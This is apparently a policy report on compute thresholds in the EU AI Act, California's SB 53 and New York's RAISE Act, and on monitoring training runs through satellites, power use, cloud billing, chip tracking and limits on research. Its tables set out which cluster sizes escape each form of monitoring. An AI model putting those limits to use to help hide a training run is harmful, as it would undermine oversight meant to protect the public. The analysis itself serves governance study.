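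The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The law also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

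| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents. Large ones: also publish and follow a safety framework |
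| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP sorts models only roughly by capability. Llama 3.1-405B is far above it and DeepSeek-V3 is at about half of it, although V3 performed at least as well. These estimates follow one of the Commission's worked examples, which assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. On those assumptions, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama come to about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek's 2.788 million for V3 come to about 5 × 10^24.

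As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer has to notify the Commission and test it. Another developer can reach the same capability below the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about eight months if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, or about eighteen months if it falls threefold. After two years at the faster rate, the requirement is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, and a training run costs roughly $1 million to $2 million at the chip prices used earlier. The new developer has only the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy. It doesn't have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks or report serious incidents. In California and New York, even the first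 model would have been exempt.

Meanwhile, as developers train with more compute, ordinary models cross the threshold. Suppose the leading developer trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and increases this fourfold each year, while a smaller company always uses a hundredth as much. The smaller company starts at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and crosses 10^25 after about 26 months, when the leader is using 10^27. Its model is then legally presumed to be among the most advanced, even though the company still uses a hundredth of the leader's compute.

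As chips get cheaper, more models will cross a fixed compute threshold. A training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million to $34 million at today's chip prices. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, that cost will fall to between $3 million and $6 million in five years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months.

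Whether it is a mistake to cover the smaller company's model depends on the purpose of the rule. The model is far behind the leader, but it has had two years of better methods, so it is probably more capable than the leader's original model. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after other companies build better ones. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the smaller company's model may well belong above the threshold.

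The Commission, however, interprets "high-impact capabilities" in its guidelines as a level that will rise as the most advanced models improve. On that interpretation, the threshold wasn't meant to catch the cheap copy trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Act is aimed at new dangers from the most advanced models, and does little about old dangers as they spread to more developers.

### What the compute count leaves out

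The Commission generally counts all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities before release. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The largest omission is the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. The count also leaves out compute used for evaluations and exploratory research.

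Suppose a teacher model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing 100 billion tokens of training data takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that text takes about the same amount. The student starts from an existing base model, and the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train that model also counts. The total is about 3.04 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. None of the teacher's 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts, although much of what the student learned depended on it.

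Whether the rules cover a distilled model also depends on who distills it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that the Commission treats a distilled version as part of the original model if the original developer makes it, but not if somebody else does. A small model that a competitor distills from a regulated one can therefore escape the rules. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 cost a tiny fraction of that, not counting their base models.

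Cheap fine-tuning raises a similar problem. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

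The base model in the example was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a third of its training compute is 10^24 FLOP. Training a 32B student on R1's outputs took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of that. If an improvement after pre-training is worth five times the training compute, which is the low end of the estimate Kembery cites, the base model would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its official count would barely change.

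California's legislature had tried a fixed threshold for fine-tuning in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill covered a fine-tuned version of a frontier model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so it too would have excluded nearly all cheap modifications.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, which is even less than the EU counts, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but developers now get much more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, so the EU's broader count looks like the better choice.

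None of these thresholds measures the compute a model uses when it answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models needed about a tenth of the training compute previously needed for a given score on science and mathematics tests. At that rate, a result that used to require 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training would require 5 × 10^24, and longer reasoning each time somebody uses the model would partly make up the difference.

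General thresholds are least useful for specialised models. The 2023 US executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. AlphaFold would still have fallen below the lower threshold, since it was trained with a thousandth of that compute.

### The argument over thresholds as a first filter

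Heim and Koessler accept most of these limitations. They argue that a threshold should only decide which models get a closer look, so that regulators can see possible large-scale risks and companies spend enough on understanding them. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs. If a model above the threshold proves harmless, its developer has lost some time and money, and the regulator can drop any precautions it imposed.

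*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in a project led by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, reaches much the same conclusion. It calls for a compute threshold that serves as a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for updating it. It also suggests uses in existing law. For example, a court could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

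Using a compute threshold as a first filter works for harmless models above it, since later tests can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. More efficient training increases the number of dangerous models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold can be badly out of date before a legislature finishes debating a new one.

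Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that builds language models, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Better data, fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without much extra training compute. The harm a model does also depends on where people use it and what safeguards it has. Cohere warns that developers will focus on staying under the threshold instead of making their models safer, and that regulators will neglect harms already happening.

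Cohere's main evidence is that small models often beat larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B. These comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because training compute doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. The Commission's guidelines list a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and one more than six times its size that took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on far more text. Cohere's comparisons between models from different years are stronger evidence, since they reflect improvements in methods and data. Cohere also has a commercial interest in lighter rules, although its proposals are fairly moderate. It wants thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and other measures alongside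 compute.

Meyers and colleagues object on legal grounds. The AI Act is supposed to be technologically neutral, so that it doesn't favour one way of building AI over another. A compute threshold favours methods that use less training compute, even if the resulting model is just as risky. It also encourages companies and officials to argue about FLOP when they should be asking what the model can do. (CERRE's project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, but Meyers and colleagues say the views are their own.)

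But they don't think the threshold was a mistake. It let the EU choose an initial set of models without a long argument over definitions. They expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gains experience, because they think only a manageable number of companies will build models with systemic risk. That is plausible if those companies are all near the frontier, but much less so if anyone with a few million dollars can build a dangerous model.

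### Updating the number

The simplest remedy is to change the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, without specifying whether to raise or lower the threshold.

The EU threshold dates from 2023. To keep covering models of the same ability three years later, it would have had to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute those models need falls 3× a year, or to 10^22 if it falls 10× a year. The second figure is below the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. To keep pace with the largest training runs, assuming that they grew fourfold a year, the threshold would have had to rise to 6.4 × 10^26, which is at least 1,700 times the threshold needed to track ability.

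Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold. Evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would a growing number of small companies that have to comply. They also consider a threshold in effective compute, which would track risk more closely but be harder to measure. For example, with 2023 as the reference year, a model trained in 2026 with 10^24 FLOP would count as 2.7 × 10^25 if efficiency had improved 3× a year and as 10^27 if it had improved 10× a year, and a developer could reasonably dispute either figure.

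Political pressure has mostly been to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. That would match the American laws and exempt many unremarkable models, but it would also leave a strong open-weight model like Kimi K3, trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP, far below the threshold.

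The Commission has moved slowly on updating the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of it a priority for the year. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April, although experts and EU governments had called for one. Its *General FAQ* gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP and mentions no replacement, so it shows no sign of a decision since April.

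### Regulating developers by size

A rule could also apply to companies instead of individual models. California and New York do this only partly, because their heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. The revenue test can therefore only reduce the number of companies covered. A company that reaches a dangerous capability with 10^25 operations escapes the heavier duties even if it earns billions, and so does a well-funded start-up that uses 10^26 operations but has hardly any revenue.

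A fully company-based rule would replace the compute threshold for individual models with a threshold for the whole company, based on a measure such as total spending on AI research. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover OpenAI by a wide margin and leave out MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Denain and Wu's figures for research compute. OpenAI couldn't avoid the rule by training a smaller model more efficiently, and officials wouldn't need to decide how to count synthetic data.

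Such a rule fits Pilz and colleagues' argument that the largest spenders will usually reach new capabilities first. It would do nothing about companies that reach them a year or two later for much less money. It would also cover a large company's harmless models unless regulators exempted them.

Meyers and colleagues suggest counting a model's users instead. This measure is simple, hard to manipulate and independent of how the developer trained the model, and it reflects how many people a failure could affect. But nobody knows the number before release or can count the people who run a downloaded copy. A model with few users can also be dangerous, because a small criminal group could do a great deal of damage with it.

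### Designating models by capability

The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Annex XIII* of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles. According to Commission guidance on AI agents, a model's degree of autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive, so designation can take account of some abilities that a compute count misses.

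The Commission's *General FAQ* explains this procedure but names no model designated on capability, though there may be one. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a law firm's copy of the provision, so designations should eventually become public. The internal note from February 2026 reportedly gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which suggests the Commission didn't expect to rely heavily on designation this year.

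Designation also takes effect later than the compute threshold does. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission before training ends, and often before it begins. If the model is below the threshold, the developer takes on the extra duties only when the Commission says it has designated the model, and by then the model may be on sale or available to download. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

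To designate a model, the Commission needs evidence of what it can do. The best source would be thorough testing by the developer, but the Act requires that testing only for models already classified as posing systemic risk. For a model that was cheap to train and comes from a company few officials have heard of, the evidence would have to come from outsiders who thought to test it.

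## Finding and limiting training runs that need few chips

Asking developers to report their own training compute works for companies that sell their models openly and have a reputation to lose. It doesn't help a regulator find an unreported run, and rival states that agreed to limit AI would want a way to verify each other's reports. Most proposals for verifying training compute therefore start with the chips.

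### How many chips a training run takes

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job, roughly 40% of its peak speed. In 90 days it performs about 3 × 10^21. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, therefore takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. (At a quarter of peak speed it would take about 5,200.)

When better methods and data reduce the compute needed for the same result, the number of chips falls in proportion:

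| Efficiency gain | Compute needed | H100s for 90 days | Power | Rental cost | Years until then, at 3× and 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | $10–21 million | – |
| 10× | 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 320 kW | $1–2.1 million | 2.1 and 1 |
| 100× | 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 32 kW | $100,000–210,000 | 4.2 and 2 |
| 1,000× | 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3 kW | $10,000–21,000 | 6.3 and 3 |

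The power figures are based on about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, and the costs are based on $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. After a thousandfold gain, the whole run would draw about as much power as an electric kettle.

The dates are rough. Newer chips do more work per second than an H100, which brings the numbers down sooner. But the largest efficiency gains may come from improvements that save less compute in small runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, so the bottom rows could take longer to reach than the table shows.

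### Signs of a large data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out the smallest cluster that each form of monitoring could detect. They measured cluster size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

The main sign of a data centre in satellite images is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

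Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres. It recognised every facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a tiny sample. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but a state that wants to hide a cluster can make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

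A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Satellites therefore can't reliably find a cluster just big enough to reach the EU threshold in that time, even before further gains in efficiency.

Small training runs are also hard to find from electricity records. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, a steady load of only 150 kW. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit, and at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Many other businesses also use that much power, and mid-sized commercial customers number in the millions. Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection.

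### What cloud providers know

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. According to Ansari, providers could use these billing records for monitoring today. Programs that analyze power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only when customers weren't trying to disguise it. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

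The 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. This is about thirty times as many chips as a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs. The order showed that such reporting was practical, but its threshold for clusters was far too high to find the smaller runs that efficient training makes possible.

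Cloud providers keep billing records for customers who rent three chips as well as those who rent 3,000, but a small bill attracts no attention. Fairly few customers spend $10 million or more in three months, so a provider can get to know each of them. Plenty of start-ups and research groups spend $100,000 to $210,000. To find a dangerous run among them, the provider would have to look at what its customers are doing, and most of them would reasonably object. Provider records also don't cover organisations that own their chips.

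### Tracking chips from the factory

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore register each chip when it leaves the factory and track it until someone installs it in a known data centre.

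Lower compute requirements don't directly weaken chip tracking, because inspectors who know where every chip is know about clusters of three as well as clusters of 3,000. But small losses matter more, since a single stolen shipment could supply a dangerous run. Much later, a factory able to make the few chips required might be small enough to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider that unlikely in the coming years. Ansari worries more about the supply chain becoming less concentrated, because China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

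Chips that companies have already sold are the harder problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and has only partial information about the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small companies that nobody has listed. But if each matched an H100, a million chips could carry out about 300 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, they could carry out about 31,000 runs at once with the same result.

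A chip could also help prove where it is. In the method closest to use, trusted servers at known locations send the chip a coded question and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also suggests asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips.

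The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking aimed at stopping smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

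The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and periodic audits would count as one. Rehman (2026) criticizes this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, arguing that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman has no legal background, but the criticism seems sound. The requirement would cover only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help find an unreported run in the United States. It may have wider value as a trial, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that the same methods could later support international agreements on AI.

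### Monitoring built into the chips

A chip could also record or limit its own work. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, although Nvidia didn't design them to resist tampering by the owner. One proposed design adds thousands of small security circuits, each of which disables part of the chip unless an authority renews its licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Other designs put a separate processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip.

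These mechanisms could work however small the training run is, because they monitor each chip individually. But nobody has built one that is secure enough. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. That is five and a half to eight years in total. Even if the compute requirement falls only 3× a year, the run that needs 3,200 chips in the example would need about eight chips after five and a half years and less than one after eight years. The older chips still in use by then might be enough for a dangerous run.

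More efficient training also makes spot checks much harder. In one proposal, chips regularly save a record of the model they are training, and inspectors examine the records of a random sample. Suppose all of the world's 20.2 million chips keep these records, and a prohibited run uses 3,200 of them. Inspectors need to check about 14,500 chips to have a 90% chance of including at least one from the run. If the run needs only 32 chips, they have to check 1.4 million, and if it needs three, more than half of the world's chips.

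The table below applies the limits found by Koopmanschap and Barten to the four cluster sizes. The entries for cloud records are inferred from the size of the bill.

| Form of monitoring | 3,200 chips | 320 chips | 32 chips | 3 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Unreliable | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | Unreliable | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cloud billing records | Run stands out | One of many large customers | Looks ordinary | Looks ordinary |
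| Tracking new chips | Works | Works | Works if very few go missing | Works if almost none go missing |
| Monitoring in each chip | Not ready | Not ready; more chips to cover | Not ready; nearly every chip to cover | Not ready; every chip to cover |

Methods that cover every chip therefore hold up best. Using them conflicts with advice from Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute to govern AI but recommend excluding small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. In 2024 a government could follow that advice and still cover all the training runs that worried it, but after a hundredfold gain in training efficiency it could no longer do both.

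### Why lowering the threshold is only half a remedy

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett separates two problems that efficiency creates for any agreement to limit training. First, a run that inspectors see can produce a dangerous model while staying below the compute threshold, so the rules allow it. States can respond by lowering the threshold, but this also prohibits more harmless runs. Second, a dangerous run can fit on a cluster so small that nobody monitors it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help if nobody sees the run, so states would have to find and monitor smaller clusters.

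How soon the second problem arises depends on the smallest cluster that an agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require licences for clusters above 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at peak speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets its threshold at a tenth of that. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. The table shows how long it would be before a 90-day run could produce it on the largest cluster each proposal does not cover.

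| Proposal | Largest uncovered cluster | Its output in 90 days | Time at 3× a year | Time at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |

Even the strictest of the three would therefore last only a few years unless the compute requirement fell more slowly. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research.

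Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Governments could reverse a failure of chip monitoring, for instance by improving the hardware, but would find it difficult to gather up chips that had spread too widely. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. This rating is a judgement, but it is hard to dispute because nobody can make researchers forget a method that works.

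Barnett's plan restricts training because running a finished model takes so few chips. If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor its use. Deleting the model wouldn't remove that need, because training normally produces many copies of the weights and many saved intermediate versions, and the developer has no reliable way to prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all.

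As training becomes more efficient, restricting training gradually loses its advantage over restricting use. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, a run that now needs 3,200 H100s would need 32, half the number of chips Moonshot AI recommends for running Kimi K3. Inspectors looking for prohibited training would then have to search clusters as small as those people use to run models.

### Training spread over many sites

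Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could use 10 GW across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. The run wouldn't be hard to notice, since each site would use more than 800 MW on average.

Another kind of training run pools chips from many contributors over the internet. Each contributor trains a copy of the model for a while and then shares a compressed summary of the changes, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented run of this kind. Contributors with at least eight recent Nvidia chips each could join or leave at any time, and together they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion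 tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens.

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a twentieth of the EU threshold and a sixth of what Kimi K2 needed. About 150 H100s in one building could have done the same work in 90 days.

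Consumer hardware can contribute too, but it takes many machines to match a small number of datacenter chips. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. This comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 19 H100s could have performed in the same time.

Pooling chips over the internet lets people without a cluster take part in training, but so far it has produced much smaller runs than data centres do. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest earlier runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. These small runs matter more as training becomes more efficient. Even if internet runs never grew beyond Covenant-72B, they could match a model that now takes 10^25 FLOP to train after about 16 months if the compute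 requirement fell tenfold a year, or after about 33 months if it fell threefold a year.

Both runs were public projects, so they don't show how well anyone could keep such a run secret. No single operator controlled the hardware in either run, and in the *Agora* run no contributor ever held the complete weights. Laws that place duties on "the developer" may therefore not clearly apply to anyone.

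Barnett suggests that an agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, or have intelligence agencies look for distributed training runs. Milton Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari cites, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require controlling practically all computers. His argument doesn't yet apply to frontier models, which still need dense clusters of specialised chips, but it applies to more of the less capable models with each gain in efficiency.

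### How much research would survive a limit on compute

If monitoring gets harder as the compute requirement falls, governments might try to slow the fall by limiting the compute available for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on past discoveries.

Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many of these innovations would have been possible under various limits.

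About half of the 36 methods could still have been developed under a cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap at the capacity of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation in total. Some of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so the researchers could show that the result was unchanged without training a whole model. But methods like these sometimes needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing the work of training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s at peak speed.

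Half of the innovations could still account for much more than half of the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute by far the largest saving of the period to the Transformer. The published experiments behind it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in just over a day, so either cap would have allowed them. A cap would have made it harder to discover how large the saving becomes at scale, but it wouldn't have stopped researchers from inventing the Transformer.

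Barnett's estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale, all of which would make a cap more effective. They also leave out methods that leading companies have never published. But researchers in 2017 weren't trying to save compute. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. A cap might also encourage researchers to look for methods that need little compute to develop and use, which would worsen the problem the cap was meant to solve.

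Limits on compute may have more effect in future. For innovations that needed substantial compute, the total compute used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If this continued until 2028, the typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. A cap well below that would then hinder typical research, though not every useful idea. For now, Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

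### Checking a ban on research

The other possibility is to restrict the research itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how states could check that others were obeying such a rule. Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI and build on the draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, so they start from the view that governments may need to halt AI development. Scher still acknowledges that restrictions on research would be hard to enforce.

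Efficiency experiments are much smaller than the training runs they improve. Eight H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, can complete 10^21 FLOP in less than four days. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". A state couldn't prove to a rival that no such experiments were taking place on its territory, even if that were true.

Watching the people involved is more realistic. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier progress, and describes 28 ways to check what they and their employers are doing. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as a US financial regulator does; it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Authorities could also review papers before publication. American secrecy laws on nuclear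 weapons and patents provide precedents for this. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the most promising ways to find a secret project.

Many researchers would also stop because the work was illegal. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls this speculative. If the compute requirement now falls tenfold a year, a 200-fold reduction takes 2.3 years. If cutting effort to 10% slowed progress in proportion, the requirement would fall only about 1.26-fold a year, and the same reduction would take 23 years. Progress might slow less than that, because the first researchers to leave might be duplicating one another's work. If it slowed only with the square root of effort, the reduction would take about seven years.

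AI systems that can do research would make secret projects harder to detect. They are easy to copy, and a small model on an ordinary computer is much harder to find than a team of experts. A secret project would still need chips but hardly any people, so there would be fewer possible whistleblowers. However, Scher notes that monitoring an AI system closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

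### The costs of restricting efficiency research

A ban would have to cover a lot of harmless work. Better data may have contributed as much to efficiency as better algorithms, and people filter and improve collections of text for many reasons. Scher acknowledges that it might be hard to define which improvements in data an agreement prohibits. Reviewers would also find it hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, so they would either stop many useful projects or let some important ones through.

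Cheaper training also benefits hospitals, small companies and countries that can't afford a frontier model. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with its risks, and thinks some delay is probably worth it for safer development. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and Barnett doesn't try to estimate the value of the lost benefits.

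A rule against publishing efficient training methods would do the most harm to research outside the large companies. In September 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs so that academics can study how such a model develops. A ban on publishing could end projects like this, as well as the small academic experiments that have supplied much of the public evidence on how fast the compute requirement falls. Regulators need that evidence to set their thresholds.

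A ban on publication alone would also favour the companies already in front. They could keep using their own methods privately, while academics and smaller companies would lose a source of ideas. If a builder with a hundredth of the leader's compute could then improve its methods only 3× a year instead of 10×, it would match the leader's present model after 4.2 years instead of two. For people worried about the spread of dangerous models, that delay is the purpose of the ban, but it also means two more years in which a few companies face less competition and less outside scrutiny. Ansari warns that leading companies might try to shape such controls in their own interest, and that authoritarian governments could abuse them. Scher also lists political repression among the dangers of the methods for checking compliance with a research ban.

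The case for restricting publication is strongest for specific methods that would make a dangerous capability much cheaper, because their discoverers can keep them private without a general ban. It is much weaker for the many small improvements that thousands of people could find independently.

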